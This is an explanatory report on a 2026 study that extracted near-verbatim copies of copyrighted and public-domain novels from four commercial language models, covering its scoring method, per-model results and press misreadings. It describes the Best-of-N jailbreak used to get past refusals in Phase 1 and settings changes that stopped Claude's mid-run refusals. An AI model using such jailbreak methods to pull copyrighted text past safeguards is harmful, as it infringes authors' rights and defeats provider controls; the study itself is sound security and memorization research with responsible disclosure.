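# Model-by-model results of the Stanford–Yale book extraction study

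## What the study tested and how a run worked

The Stanford–Yale book extraction study tested how much of a published book a commercial language model can reproduce almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to extract thirteen books from four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 3 from xAI. One model produced four of the books almost whole, while some other attempts produced nothing that counted as extraction. Authors, publishers and AI companies are disputing such output in court because a long copied passage is evidence of both what a company trained its model on and what its customers can get out of it.

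### Memorization and extraction

A language model writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and an English word takes about 1.3 to 1.4 of them. At each step the model uses the text so far to calculate how likely every possible token is to come next. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are typically billions of numbers. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability.

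A model mostly learns general things from training, such as grammar, facts and style. For some passages, though, it will continue from the first words with the rest in the original wording. Memorization is the encoding of particular training text in a model's parameters. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized training text word for word or nearly so. Extraction is therefore evidence of memorization, but a failed extraction is weak evidence against it, since a particular test may not draw out a passage that is in the parameters.

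Researchers usually test memorization by taking 100 tokens from the training data, giving the model the first 50, and checking whether its next 50 (about 38 words) match exactly. A whole book is much harder to reproduce because small errors add up, and the first Harry Potter novel has more than 100,000 tokens. A model that picks the right next token 99% of the time will get 50 in a row right about 60% of the time, but 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 tries.

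Researchers have done most of this work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and examine them. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues extracted entire books almost word for word from one such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using only a short piece of text as a starting point. Three of the four Stanford–Yale researchers also worked on that project. Because the model was open-weight, the team could control how the software chose each token. For the first Harry Potter book, they had it follow several candidate continuations at once and keep the most probable, which made the result exactly repeatable.

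A production model is a language model that a company sells as a service, through a chat page or a programming interface, with safeguards. The customer sends text and receives text, but usually can't see the probabilities behind the model's output. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests and uses separate filters to check what goes in and what comes out. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do something its safeguards would have it refuse.

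Even when no safeguard intervenes, a model trained for conversation tends to reply to half a sentence from a novel instead of finishing it. The 50-token test therefore mostly fails on production models, even if they have memorized the text.

In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got around these obstacles with a simple and now well-known jailbreak that extracted training text from ChatGPT. The longest verbatim string they obtained was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words. Their inputs were unrelated to the output, so they could not choose what to extract. They identified training text by looking for exact matches of at least 50 tokens in a large collection of data of the kind that developers probably train on. Ahmed and colleagues instead picked a particular book beforehand and tried to extract as much of it as possible, in order, starting from the first page.

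### Authors, dates and disclosure

Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper, Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang wrote the paper. All four list Stanford as their affiliation, and Cooper also lists Yale. Cooper was a full-time Microsoft employee throughout the tests and until December 2025. The paper includes a note that readers should not attribute its results to Microsoft.

The tests ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025. The authors kept this period short because companies keep changing their production models, and they wanted to test the same set of books on all four systems before any changed. On 9 September they told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI what they had found and that they intended to publish it after 90 days. Computer security researchers commonly allow such a delay so that companies can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged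 the message; the authors report no acknowledgement from xAI. When the 90 days ended on 9 December, they found that the method still worked on some of the systems. They published on 6 January 2026.

The authors released full comparisons of Claude's text with the originals of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain. They published only short excerpts for the books still in copyright, so readers can't fully check those results and must rely on the authors' counts.

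### The four models

The tests used the companies' APIs, where the customer specifies a model by name. Two of the four model names end in a date that identifies a specific release. The names for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 have no date, so they identify the version less precisely.

Most of the runs would be hard to repeat now. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*, though partner-operated platforms have their own schedules. Ahmed and colleagues had already noticed on 29 November 2025 that the model was missing from Anthropic's chat page. GPT-4.1 is still on sale, but OpenAI announced its withdrawal on 14 October 2026 and will shut it down on 14 January 2027.

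Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages. On 18 September 2026 it limited the 2.5 models to customers who had used them before, but said it was not yet withdrawing them. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, has a 2 November notice that Google was withdrawing Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 1 December notice that requests for it now go automatically to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who reran the study's Gemini tests today under the old model name would therefore get answers from the newer model.

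| Model | Version in the tests | Training cut-off | On offer in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | October 2024 | No, on Anthropic's own platforms; retired 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | June 2024 | Yes, until 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | gemini-2.5-pro | January 2025 | No, on the Gemini programming interface; requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
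| Grok 3 | grok-3 | November 2024 | Unconfirmed |

The training cut-off is the date when the model's knowledge ends, according to the company. The four dates are at most seven months apart, which makes no difference for the thirteen books because the newest dates from 2012.

### The books

Eleven of the thirteen books are in copyright in the United States. The lengths below are the word counts the study used to calculate its percentages.

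| Book | Author | Year | Length in words | US status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | J.K. Rowling | 1998 | 82,382 | In copyright |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | J.K. Rowling | 2000 | 198,267 | In copyright |
| *1984* | George Orwell | 1949 | 100,024 | In copyright |
| *The Hobbit* | J.R.R. Tolkien | 1937 | 95,343 | In copyright |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | J.D. Salinger | 1951 | 73,566 | In copyright |
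| *A Game of Thrones* | George R.R. Martin | 1996 | 292,416 | In copyright |
| *Beloved* | Toni Morrison | 1987 | 97,759 | In copyright |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | Dan Brown | 2003 | 139,537 | In copyright |
| *The Hunger Games* | Suzanne Collins | 2008 | 99,964 | In copyright |
| *Catch-22* | Joseph Heller | 1961 | 174,344 | In copyright |
| *The Duchess War* | Courtney Milan | 2012 | Not given | In copyright |
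| *Frankenstein* | Mary Shelley | 1818 | 69,704 | Public domain |
| *The Great Gatsby* | F. Scott Fitzgerald | 1925 | 48,177 | Public domain |

The researchers chose most of the thirteen books from those that Cooper and colleagues had found Llama 3.1 70B to have memorized heavily. This non-random selection was a sensible way to test whether extraction from production models is possible at all. But an average over the thirteen would be a poor guide to results for an ordinary novel, which fewer people have copied, quoted and put online.

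The reference copies came from Books3, a collection of books that has circulated on the internet since 2020 and is part of several common training datasets. The companies have not disclosed exactly what they trained on. Public statements and court cases suggest that the training data very likely included books, but the researchers had to infer from the output whether it included a given book. They therefore count only long passages as extraction, and except where they recovered a whole book, they claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data.

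They also needed a negative control, a book published too late to be in any model's training data, on which extraction should fail. They used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown released digitally on 31 July 2025, six months after the latest of the four training cut-offs and about two weeks before the tests began. If the method had produced long matches with this novel, matches with the other books could not have counted as evidence of memorization. Extraction from the novel failed at the first step, as it should have, and produced no long matches.

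### Phase 1: will the model continue the opening?

To start a run, the researchers split the first sentence or two of a book into two parts. They gave the model the first part, with an instruction to continue it exactly as in the original, and withheld the second part as the target.

To score the reply they looked for the longest unbroken run of words that it shared with the target, and divided the length of that run by the length of the target:

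score = words in the longest shared run ÷ words in the target

To pass, a reply had to score at least 0.6, meaning that an unbroken word-for-word match covered at least 60% of the target text. If the target is 50 words long, a reply that contains 30 of them in an unbroken run scores 0.6 and passes, whatever else it contains. A reply that gets 48 of the 50 right, but has a wrong word after every 16 correct ones, scores only 16 ÷ 50, or 0.32, and fails. A few scattered errors can therefore lower the score more than a large missing section. *The Catcher in the Rye* barely passed on two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, with a best score of 0.608 on each.

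The researchers chose 0.6 because in early trials the later part of the procedure did not work for anything below it. They do not count a pass as extraction, because the target is short and the opening lines of famous novels appear in reviews, quizzes and lists of quotations. A model could have learned those lines without being trained on the rest of the book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a known jailbreak called Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered versions of the instruction until a reply passes, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per book. N is the number of attempts, which is zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The limit is generous, since if each attempt had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards, at least one success in 10,000 attempts would be almost certain. At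 1 in 10,000, the chance would still be about 63%.

If no reply reached the pass mark, the attempt on that book ended there.

### Phase 2: asking for more

After a pass, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. Each reply was limited in length, so a run could take hundreds of requests. The text produced so far stayed in the conversation, and the model had to continue from it. As long as the output followed the book, the model had a growing piece of the original to work from. Once it drifted into invented scenes, every later request built on the invention, and nobody stepped in to restore the correct text. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many runs matched at least part of the first chapter and then drifted away from the book in this way.

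The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to zero for all four models, so each model always chose the most probable token. A production model may still give different answers to the same prompt, because other parts of the company's system can vary. Several other settings differed between models because the researchers tuned them to extract the most text from each.

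A run could end in any of four ways:

- The model refused. A program searched each reply for stock phrases of refusal and stopped the run when it found one.
- The reply contained a phrase that normally comes after the last page of a book, such as "THE END" or "About the Author".
- The run used up its allowance of requests. This was between 200 and 600 depending on the model, except that the researchers let Claude 3.7 Sonnet go on to 1,000 for *The Hobbit* because text from the book was still coming.
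- The company's server returned an error. This cut short some of the runs on Grok 3.

How a run ended affects how to interpret its result. If the model refused to continue, it may well have memorized more of the book than it output. A server error is unrelated to memorization. If the run used up its allowance, a long novel may be unfinished. A closing phrase such as "THE END" is the nearest thing to a natural end, but a model can also write one after departing from the book into its own version of the story.

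In the main runs, the researchers gave the model the opening words of the book in Phase 1 and no other text from the book or information about it. They did not correct its output in Phase 2. In their first trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they used the book's last sentence as the signal to stop. After noticing that the model tended to add "THE END" when it reached the end of a book, they switched to general closing phrases so that the procedure would not depend on any more of the original. They supplied the first sentence of every chapter as well, but only in a separate set of runs on GPT-4.1.

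A match deep inside a novel is therefore strong evidence of memorization. Neither a reader nor a program can work out the wording of the tenth chapter of *1984* from the book's first sentence alone. If several hundred words of that chapter appear in the output in the right order, memorization is by far the most likely source.

After each run, the researchers joined the Phase 1 reply and all the Phase 2 replies into one text and compared it with the Books3 copy. They then calculated near-verbatim recall, the percentage of the book that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For most pairings of model and book, they report only the run that yielded the most text.

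## How the percentage of a book is calculated

Near-verbatim recall (nv-recall) is the number of matched words divided by the number of words in the book. Deciding which words count as matched is hard because a run can produce 100,000 words in which copied pages alternate with invented ones, and any two English novels have thousands of short phrases in common.

### Finding the matched words

The researchers first cleaned both texts so that typographical differences would not hide a match. They converted everything to lower case, standardized quotation marks, dashes and ellipses, and removed the underscores that mark italics in Books3. They left other punctuation in place and counted any text between two spaces as one word, so if the model leaves out a comma, the word before it counts as wrong.

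A program then compared the two texts in five steps:

1. It finds the longest run of words that appears identically in both texts, then searches the text before and after that run in the same way until no shared runs remain.
2. It joins neighbouring runs into one block where no more than two unmatched words lie between them in either text. The gap in the book and the gap in the output may differ in length by one word at most.
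3. It drops every block with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. It joins the remaining blocks again, this time across gaps of up to ten words that differ in length by no more than three.
5. It keeps only the blocks with at least 100 matched words.

A single round of strict joining would leave a faithful passage in pieces too short to keep, while a single round of loose joining could join stray phrases. The method therefore drops small blocks between the strict and loose rounds, so that the loose round joins only substantial pieces. The researchers tried various limits and chose the strictest that still recovered passages broken up by changes in punctuation.

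The matched words in the surviving blocks are then added up, and the rest is arithmetic:

near-verbatim recall = matched words ÷ words in the book

missing words = words in the book − matched words

additional words = words in the output − matched words

For example, the study's copy of the first Harry Potter book has 82,382 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 78,422 words, of which 76,001 matched the book. Recall is 76,001 ÷ 82,382, or 92.3%. The output was missing 6,381 of the book's words and had 2,421 additional words.

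### A passage from *Frankenstein*

The paper illustrates the procedure with a short passage from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *Frankenstein*. Small formatting differences break the passage into six runs of words that match the book exactly. The first round of joining merges the four middle runs into one block, leaving three blocks. Each has at least 20 words, so it survives the first cut, but none has 100. The second round joins them into a single block of 141 matched words, which is long enough to keep.

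That stretch of the book is 150 words long, and the other nine words lie in the gaps. Each gap in this passage is as long in the book as in the output, so the nine words must form three one-word gaps, which the first round closes, and two three-word gaps, which only the second round can close. The researchers count only the words that match, even inside a block they have accepted. They thought counting all 150 would also have been reasonable. Counting only the matching words lowers the score for this passage by 6%.

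As a contrasting example, the paper gives an excerpt from Gemini 2.5 Pro's output for *The Da Vinci Code*. The excerpt shares some runs of words with the novel, but they are too short and scattered to pass the filters, so it adds nothing to the score.

### Why the score undercounts

The program matches the two texts in order. If a model reproduces a chapter in the wrong place, the program may fail to match it, and its words then count both as missing book text and as additional output. Each part of the book counts only once, so repeated passages don't raise recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version of *The Great Gatsby* repeats long stretches, which helps explain why it is 52,192 words long when the novel has 48,177.

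Frequent small errors can lower the score even more. Suppose a model gets 19 words right, then three wrong, and repeats this pattern for ten pages. The gaps are too wide for the first round of joining and the runs are too short to pass the first filter, so recall is zero even though 86% of the words are correct. If the model gets 20 words right before every three wrong ones, 87% of the words are correct and all of those count. A model may therefore score low even when it has copied a good deal of the text recognizably.

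Requiring exact matches throughout would miss even more. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured this on OLMo 2 32B, an open-weight model with public training data. It found that 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when near matches also counted. It defined a near match by edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The method suits short passages and requires token probabilities, so it would not work on most production models.

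In principle, the Stanford–Yale procedure could also overcount. The first round of joining sets no minimum length for a run, so common words such as "the", each at the same place in both texts, could be joined into a block. The researchers tested an extra edit-distance check to exclude such chains. It made no substantive difference to the results, and they left it out.

### From a long match to memorization

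The researchers' inference from the output to the training data is an argument with three premises and two conclusions:

1. The output contains a passage of at least 100 words that matches the book almost word for word.
2. The prompt did not contain those words, so the model did not copy them from there.
3. A model that had not memorized the passage would almost never produce that wording just by predicting fluent English.
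4. The wording must therefore come from the model's parameters, which means that the model has memorized the passage.
5. A model can memorize only what is in its training data, so the data included the passage or a near copy of it.

This argument does not show which source the text came from. A 100-word passage could have entered the training data from a pirated e-book, a licensed one or a long quotation on a website. Quotations become a less plausible source as the recovered text approaches a whole novel.

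The requirement about the prompt matters because models are good at repeating what they have just read. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the simplest example, in which a chatbot is given the first sentence of Harry Potter and repeats it on request, showing only that it can follow an instruction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with the conversational version of OLMo 2 32B. The model correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from outside it, so its success at repeating a passage was not evidence that it had memorized it.

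The main Stanford–Yale runs avoid this problem because the researchers supplied only a book's opening words. A model could still copy from its own earlier replies, but repeating a page does not raise recall, because each part of the book counts once.

It is harder to tell whether a model could produce a long match by fluent prediction alone. Suppose that a model imitating a novelist gives the novelist's actual next token a probability of one half every time. It would get ten tokens in a row right about once in 1,000 tries, 50 in a row about once in 10^15, and 135 in a row, or roughly 100 words, about once in 4 × 10^40. In real prose the probability varies, since a stock phrase is much easier to predict than a description of a face. To find out how predictable text is without memorization, researchers have to test models on text the models have never seen.

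### Comparing books a model has and has not seen

Cooper and colleagues ran such tests in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage word for word. Cooper and Percy Liang also worked on the Stanford–Yale study, so the tests are not an independent check.

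With continuations of ten tokens, the model succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. Anyone who had tested only the training passages would have attributed the full 7.54% to memorization. With continuations of 50 tokens, the model succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and on one supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to be in the training data.

The researchers also compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. Two of the four are in the Stanford–Yale study. The researchers paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025, and *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, published the same year. For every stretch of 50 tokens, they calculated how likely the model was to continue with exactly the next 50. They then removed quotations from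 older works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" in Collins's novel, because the model could have memorized those from other sources.

In the text that remained, the most predictable passage in each new book had a probability of between about 10^-27 and 10^-21. Even at the upper end, a 95% chance of seeing that passage would require about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. The Stanford–Yale runs produced passages more than twice as long as these within a few hundred requests.

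This strongly supports the inference from long matches, but it comes from other models and from exact continuations of short prompts. Nobody has reported such a comparison for the four production models. The study's own negative control, a single novel by a different author, failed in Phase 1, so the researchers never scored a long continuation of a book that the models could not have seen. A closer test would run the whole procedure on several recent novels by the writers whose books the study used.

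The gap hardly matters for the largest results, which include unbroken blocks of thousands of words, but it matters more for the smallest. Grok 3's score for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* is based on exactly 100 matched words, the minimum. Even that is more than twice as long as the 50 tokens Cooper gives as the field's usual minimum.

Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorize much more than anyone could realistically extract. For Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages more probable than anything in the newer Dan Brown novel, but only 12.3% lies in passages that would almost certainly come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. They now propose to call a passage extractably memorized only if it is both more probable than comparable unseen text and almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. The Stanford–Yale percentages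 mostly come from single runs, so they show that the text came out, but not how reliably it would come out again.

### A similar-looking score with a lower bar

Other studies can calculate the percentage of a book quite differently. Cooper wrote the September 2026 note to criticize *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that reported coverage of up to 85–90% of a book after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The paper's score counted any matching run of five or more words and pooled the runs from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed plot summaries of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes have assembled a short match from words in the summary.

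In 24 of the 243 pairings of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with its excerpt. In a control test, GPT-4o trained on synthetic stories instead of real novels still reached 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*, although the longest exact run in any one output was 18 words. Near-verbatim recall is a much stricter measure. It uses one continuous run of the procedure, follows the order of the book and counts only matches of at least 100 words. Cooper helped to design it and so has an interest in the comparison, but the definitions clearly show the difference in the length of the matches.

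### Two sets of Harry Potter figures

The best-known results are for the first Harry Potter book, and the paper contains two versions of them. For every model, the percentages in the abstract and main text are slightly higher than those calculated from the matched words and book lengths in the appendix's detailed table.

| Model | Main text | Matched words in the appendix | Recall for a book of 82,382 words |
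|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 76,001 | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 60,974 | 74.0% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 56,870 | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 3,182 | 3.9% |

The January 2026 version of the paper does not explain the difference. Ahmed and colleagues repeat the higher figures on their project page without a correction.

The cause of the discrepancy between the two sets is unknown, but a different book length alone would not explain it. The appendix's matched word counts produce the main-text percentages only if the book is about 79,400 words long for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but about 80,900 for Grok 3. Cooper later gave the novel's length as about 77,000 words. At that length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 76,001 matched words would be 98.7% of the book, which fits neither set.

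The choice doesn't change the order of the four results or the main finding that three of the models produced most of the book. It does affect the main text's claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books. By the appendix table, only three pass that mark, and Harry Potter is just below it. The main text and the table also differ on GPT-4.1 and *A Game of Thrones*. The main text reports no matched words, while the table lists 226, which is still less than 0.1% of the novel. The table is better for calculations because readers can check each percentage against the word counts.

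### Misreadings in the press

Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *Researchers Just Found Something That Could Shake the AI Industry*, reported the main-text percentages as rates of "accuracy". That word suggests the share of a model's output that was right, but the percentages measure recall, the share of the book that was extracted. The article also applied the 95.8% figure to "entire books", although it belongs to Harry Potter alone.

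A model's recall, the percentage of the book it reproduced, can be very different from the match share of its output, which is matched words divided by words generated. In GPT-4.1's Harry Potter run, the 3,182 matched words are only 3.9% of the novel but 73.7% of the 4,315 words the model generated. The paper does not report match share, but anyone can calculate it from the paper's table. For the same book, it is 96.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 78.9% for Grok 3. GPT-4.1's match share is close to Grok 3's, but its recall is about one eighteenth of Grok 3's.

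A more serious mistake appears in a chart caption in The Decoder's *Researchers extract up to 96% of Harry Potter word-for-word*. The chart shows the results for *A Game of Thrones*, with separate bars for matched, missing and additional words and a line marking the novel's length. According to the caption, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted nearly the entire text, Grok 3 slightly less and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only a fraction.

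The bars that almost reach the line show the missing words. GPT-4.1 failed to reproduce 292,190 of the novel's 292,416 words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reproduce 292,061. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most matched words of the four models (16,501, or 5.6% of the book), although the caption puts it last. The body of the same article correctly reports a recall of zero for GPT-4.1, as the paper's main text does.

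## Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reproduced four books almost whole

Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced far more text from the books than the other three models, but the test conditions differed too much to conclude that it had memorized more. Its runs yielded about 481,500 matched words, 59% of them from four books that it reproduced almost whole: *The Great Gatsby*, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Ahmed and colleagues infer that an entire book was in a model's training data only from these four results. *1984* and the Harry Potter novel are still in copyright in the United States.

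### The Harry Potter run

The plain instruction failed on the first Harry Potter novel, but the 258th jailbreak attempt produced a reply that contained the whole target and scored a perfect 1.0. GPT-4.1 needed about 20 times as many attempts to reach its best score on the same book.

In early runs with this novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also refused partway through Phase 2. The researchers changed their request settings until the refusals stopped, then used the new settings for every book. It did not refuse to continue in any of the final runs. The results therefore depend on these adjustments as well as on the jailbreak. An ordinary customer who asked for the next page of the novel would probably have been refused.

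The final Harry Potter run cost about $120. It ended after 480 requests to continue, well short of its limit of 600, most likely because the model had reached the end of the book. Recall was 92.3%, or 95.8% according to the paper's main text. The longest near-verbatim passage was 6,658 words, about 8% of the novel. That is more than nine times the length of the longest string that Nasr and colleagues extracted from ChatGPT in 2023.

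Ahmed and colleagues also tried the procedure on Anthropic's chat page. They report that it worked there too, without giving figures.

### Results for the twelve books

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed Phase 1 on every book except *The Duchess War*, on which all four models failed. In the table, N is the number of attempts needed to reach the best Phase 1 score, so an earlier attempt may have passed with a lower score. The costs are for Phase 2 only. Phase 1 was cheap even when it took thousands of attempts.

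| Book | N | Requests to continue | Words generated | Matched words | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 6 | 317 | 52,192 | 46,972 | 97.5% | $39.85 |
| *1984* | 6 | 538 | 99,071 | 95,512 | 95.5% | $113.12 |
| *Frankenstein* | 43 | 374 | 69,353 | 65,714 | 94.3% | $55.41 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 258 | 480 | 78,422 | 76,001 | 92.3% | $119.97 |
| *The Hobbit* | 23 | 1,000 | 167,153 | 66,891 | 70.2% | $134.87 |
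| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 6 | 600 | 96,703 | 70,660 | 35.6% | $133.12 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 23 | 600 | 105,854 | 32,581 | 32.6% | $140.52 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 6 | 148 | 26,323 | 7,396 | 10.1% | $11.17 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 6 | 562 | 92,569 | 16,501 | 5.6% | $124.49 |
| *Beloved* | 6 | 600 | 101,813 | 1,957 | 2.0% | $189.20 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 2,143 | 532 | 87,552 | 1,081 | 0.8% | $152.46 |
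| *Catch-22* | 23 | 419 | 74,597 | 243 | 0.1% | $69.25 |

A low recall can still mean a lot of copied text. *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* had a recall of only 35.6%, but its 70,660 matched words exceed the 65,714 from *Frankenstein*, which had a recall of 94.3%. Even the 5.6% for *A Game of Thrones* represents 16,501 words. No passage from that novel was longer than 1,091 words, so the matches must come from at least 16 passages.

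The nine low attempt counts may not be independent measurements of how easy the model was to jailbreak. Six books have an N of 6 and three have an N of 23. The software generated the altered instructions in a repeatable order, so the researchers probably tried the same sequence on each book, and the same two alterations may account for all nine successes.

Success in Phase 1 was also a poor predictor of success in Phase 2. The model got a perfect score on the openings of *Beloved* and *Catch-22* within 23 attempts, but then produced only 2,200 matched words from the two novels combined. It produced 7,396 from *The Catcher in the Rye*, where it had barely passed Phase 1.

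### How the limit on requests affected recall

Recall depends on how much text the model generates as well as on how much of that text matches the book:

recall = (words generated ÷ words in the book) × match share of the output

If the output is shorter than the book, recall can't reach 100% even if every word matches. In the three Claude runs that stopped at 600 requests, the model generated about 97,000 to 106,000 words. *1984*, with 100,024 words, just fitted within the limit. *The Da Vinci Code*, *Catch-22*, *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* and *A Game of Thrones* are all much longer, so none of them could have been reproduced in full, however much the model had memorized.

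The table splits the recall for six of the books into these two factors.

| Book | Words generated ÷ words in the book | Match share of the output | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.2% | 96.9% | 92.3% |
| *The Hobbit* | 175.3% | 40.0% | 70.2% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 48.8% | 73.1% | 35.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 105.9% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
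| *A Game of Thrones* | 31.7% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| *Beloved* | 104.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The limit had the clearest effect on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*. The run stopped after 600 requests, when the model had generated 96,703 words. The novel has 198,267, so recall could not have exceeded 48.8%. At the same pace, the model would have needed about 1,230 requests to reach the novel's length. If 73% of that longer output had matched, recall would have been about 73%. This estimate is optimistic because the output often drifts away from the book as a run goes on. The match share is an average over the whole run, so it does not show whether the last few thousand words still followed the novel.

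*The Hunger Games* has nearly the same recall for a different reason. The model generated more words than the novel contains, but less than a third of them matched its text. Raising the limit would have helped only if the output had still been following the book or had returned to it.

The limit explains even less of the result for *Beloved*. The model generated 101,813 words from one starting point in the 97,759-word novel, but only 1,957 matched. The model may have memorized more than 2% of *Beloved*. The researchers extracted more text from GPT-4.1 when they restarted it at each chapter of a book, but they did not try this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

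The researchers allowed up to 1,000 requests for *The Hobbit* but stopped at 600 for *The Hunger Games* and *Beloved*, so its recall of 70.2% is not directly comparable with theirs. The longer run also produced 100,262 additional words, more than the length of the novel. These may include repeated passages, passages out of order and invented scenes, but Ahmed and colleagues do not say how much of each.

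The runs for *A Game of Thrones*, *The Da Vinci Code*, *Catch-22* and *The Catcher in the Rye* also ended before the limit, with much of each book missing. The paper does not give the reason for each, but it rules out refusals and mentions server errors mainly for Grok 3. The runs most likely ended because the model wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END" after departing from the original story. Using all 600 requests would have made little difference for *A Game of Thrones*, since they would have produced only about a third of the novel's length.

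### How clean the four copies are

*The Great Gatsby* has the highest recall of the four near-complete books but the lowest match share. Of the 52,192 words the model generated, 5,220 do not count as matched, so the match share is 90.0%, compared with 94.8% for *Frankenstein*, 96.4% for *1984* and 96.9% for Harry Potter. Ahmed and colleagues found extensive repetition on pages 114–132 of their published comparison, which makes the copy worse to read but does not lower its recall. They found that the other three copies were cleaner, without such repeats.

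Those copies still lack 3,990 words of *Frankenstein*, 4,512 of *1984* and 6,381 of Harry Potter, though punctuation errors may account for some of these. The Harry Potter matches must fall into at least 12 separate passages, since they total 76,001 words and the longest passage is 6,658. The differences between these passages are too large for the matching program to bridge. The longest passage from *Frankenstein* is 8,732 words, so the matches in that book fall into at least eight passages.

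Someone reading only the output would probably notice a scene that appeared twice, but would have a much harder time finding a changed word or a missing sentence.

### Why long runs were expensive

Most of the cost came from text that the model had already written, because Anthropic charged for processing the conversation again with every request. In the Harry Potter run, the model generated 117,843 tokens but processed 28,987,543 tokens of input, about 246 times as many.

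Each request included the conversation so far, which averaged about half its final length over the whole run, or roughly 59,000 tokens. Multiplying that by 480 requests gives 28.3 million input tokens, close to the reported total. Doubling a run's length therefore roughly quadruples the input, because it doubles both the number of requests and their average length. For example, the *1984* run had 1.44 times as many requests as the *Frankenstein* run and 2.04 times as much input.

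The researchers had to pay for a long output whether or not it matched the book. *Beloved* was the most expensive run, at $189.20, and cost almost ten cents per matched word, compared with about a sixth of a cent for Harry Potter. The twelve runs cost about $1,283 in total, and Ahmed and colleagues give cost as one reason for testing so few books. They also acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate books.

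The cost of each run is an estimate. Anthropic's bills gave daily totals, which the researchers divided among each day's runs according to how many tokens each used. The bills also appeared to include an extra charge for long requests, which the researchers could not find explained in the published prices. Six runs work out at about $3.07 per million input tokens and the other six at about $4.14. The extra charge may explain this difference, and why the Harry Potter run cost more than the longer *1984* run.

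Two of the input totals are also surprisingly low. If each request had included the whole conversation, the run for *The Hobbit* would have used about 125 million input tokens and the run for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* about 44 million. The paper lists 32 million for each and doesn't explain why. The researchers may have sent only part of the conversation in some requests, or the totals may be incomplete, in which case the two runs cost more than the table shows.

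### Anthropic's response

Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' notice. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), an article about the study and related research, reports that none of the AI companies it mentions, including Anthropic, agreed to an interview.

According to The Atlantic, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Google told the office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and the article says Anthropic has made similar claims but does not quote them. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are strong evidence against the idea that a model retains only general patterns of language, because such patterns would not enable it to reproduce 95,512 words of *1984* in order.

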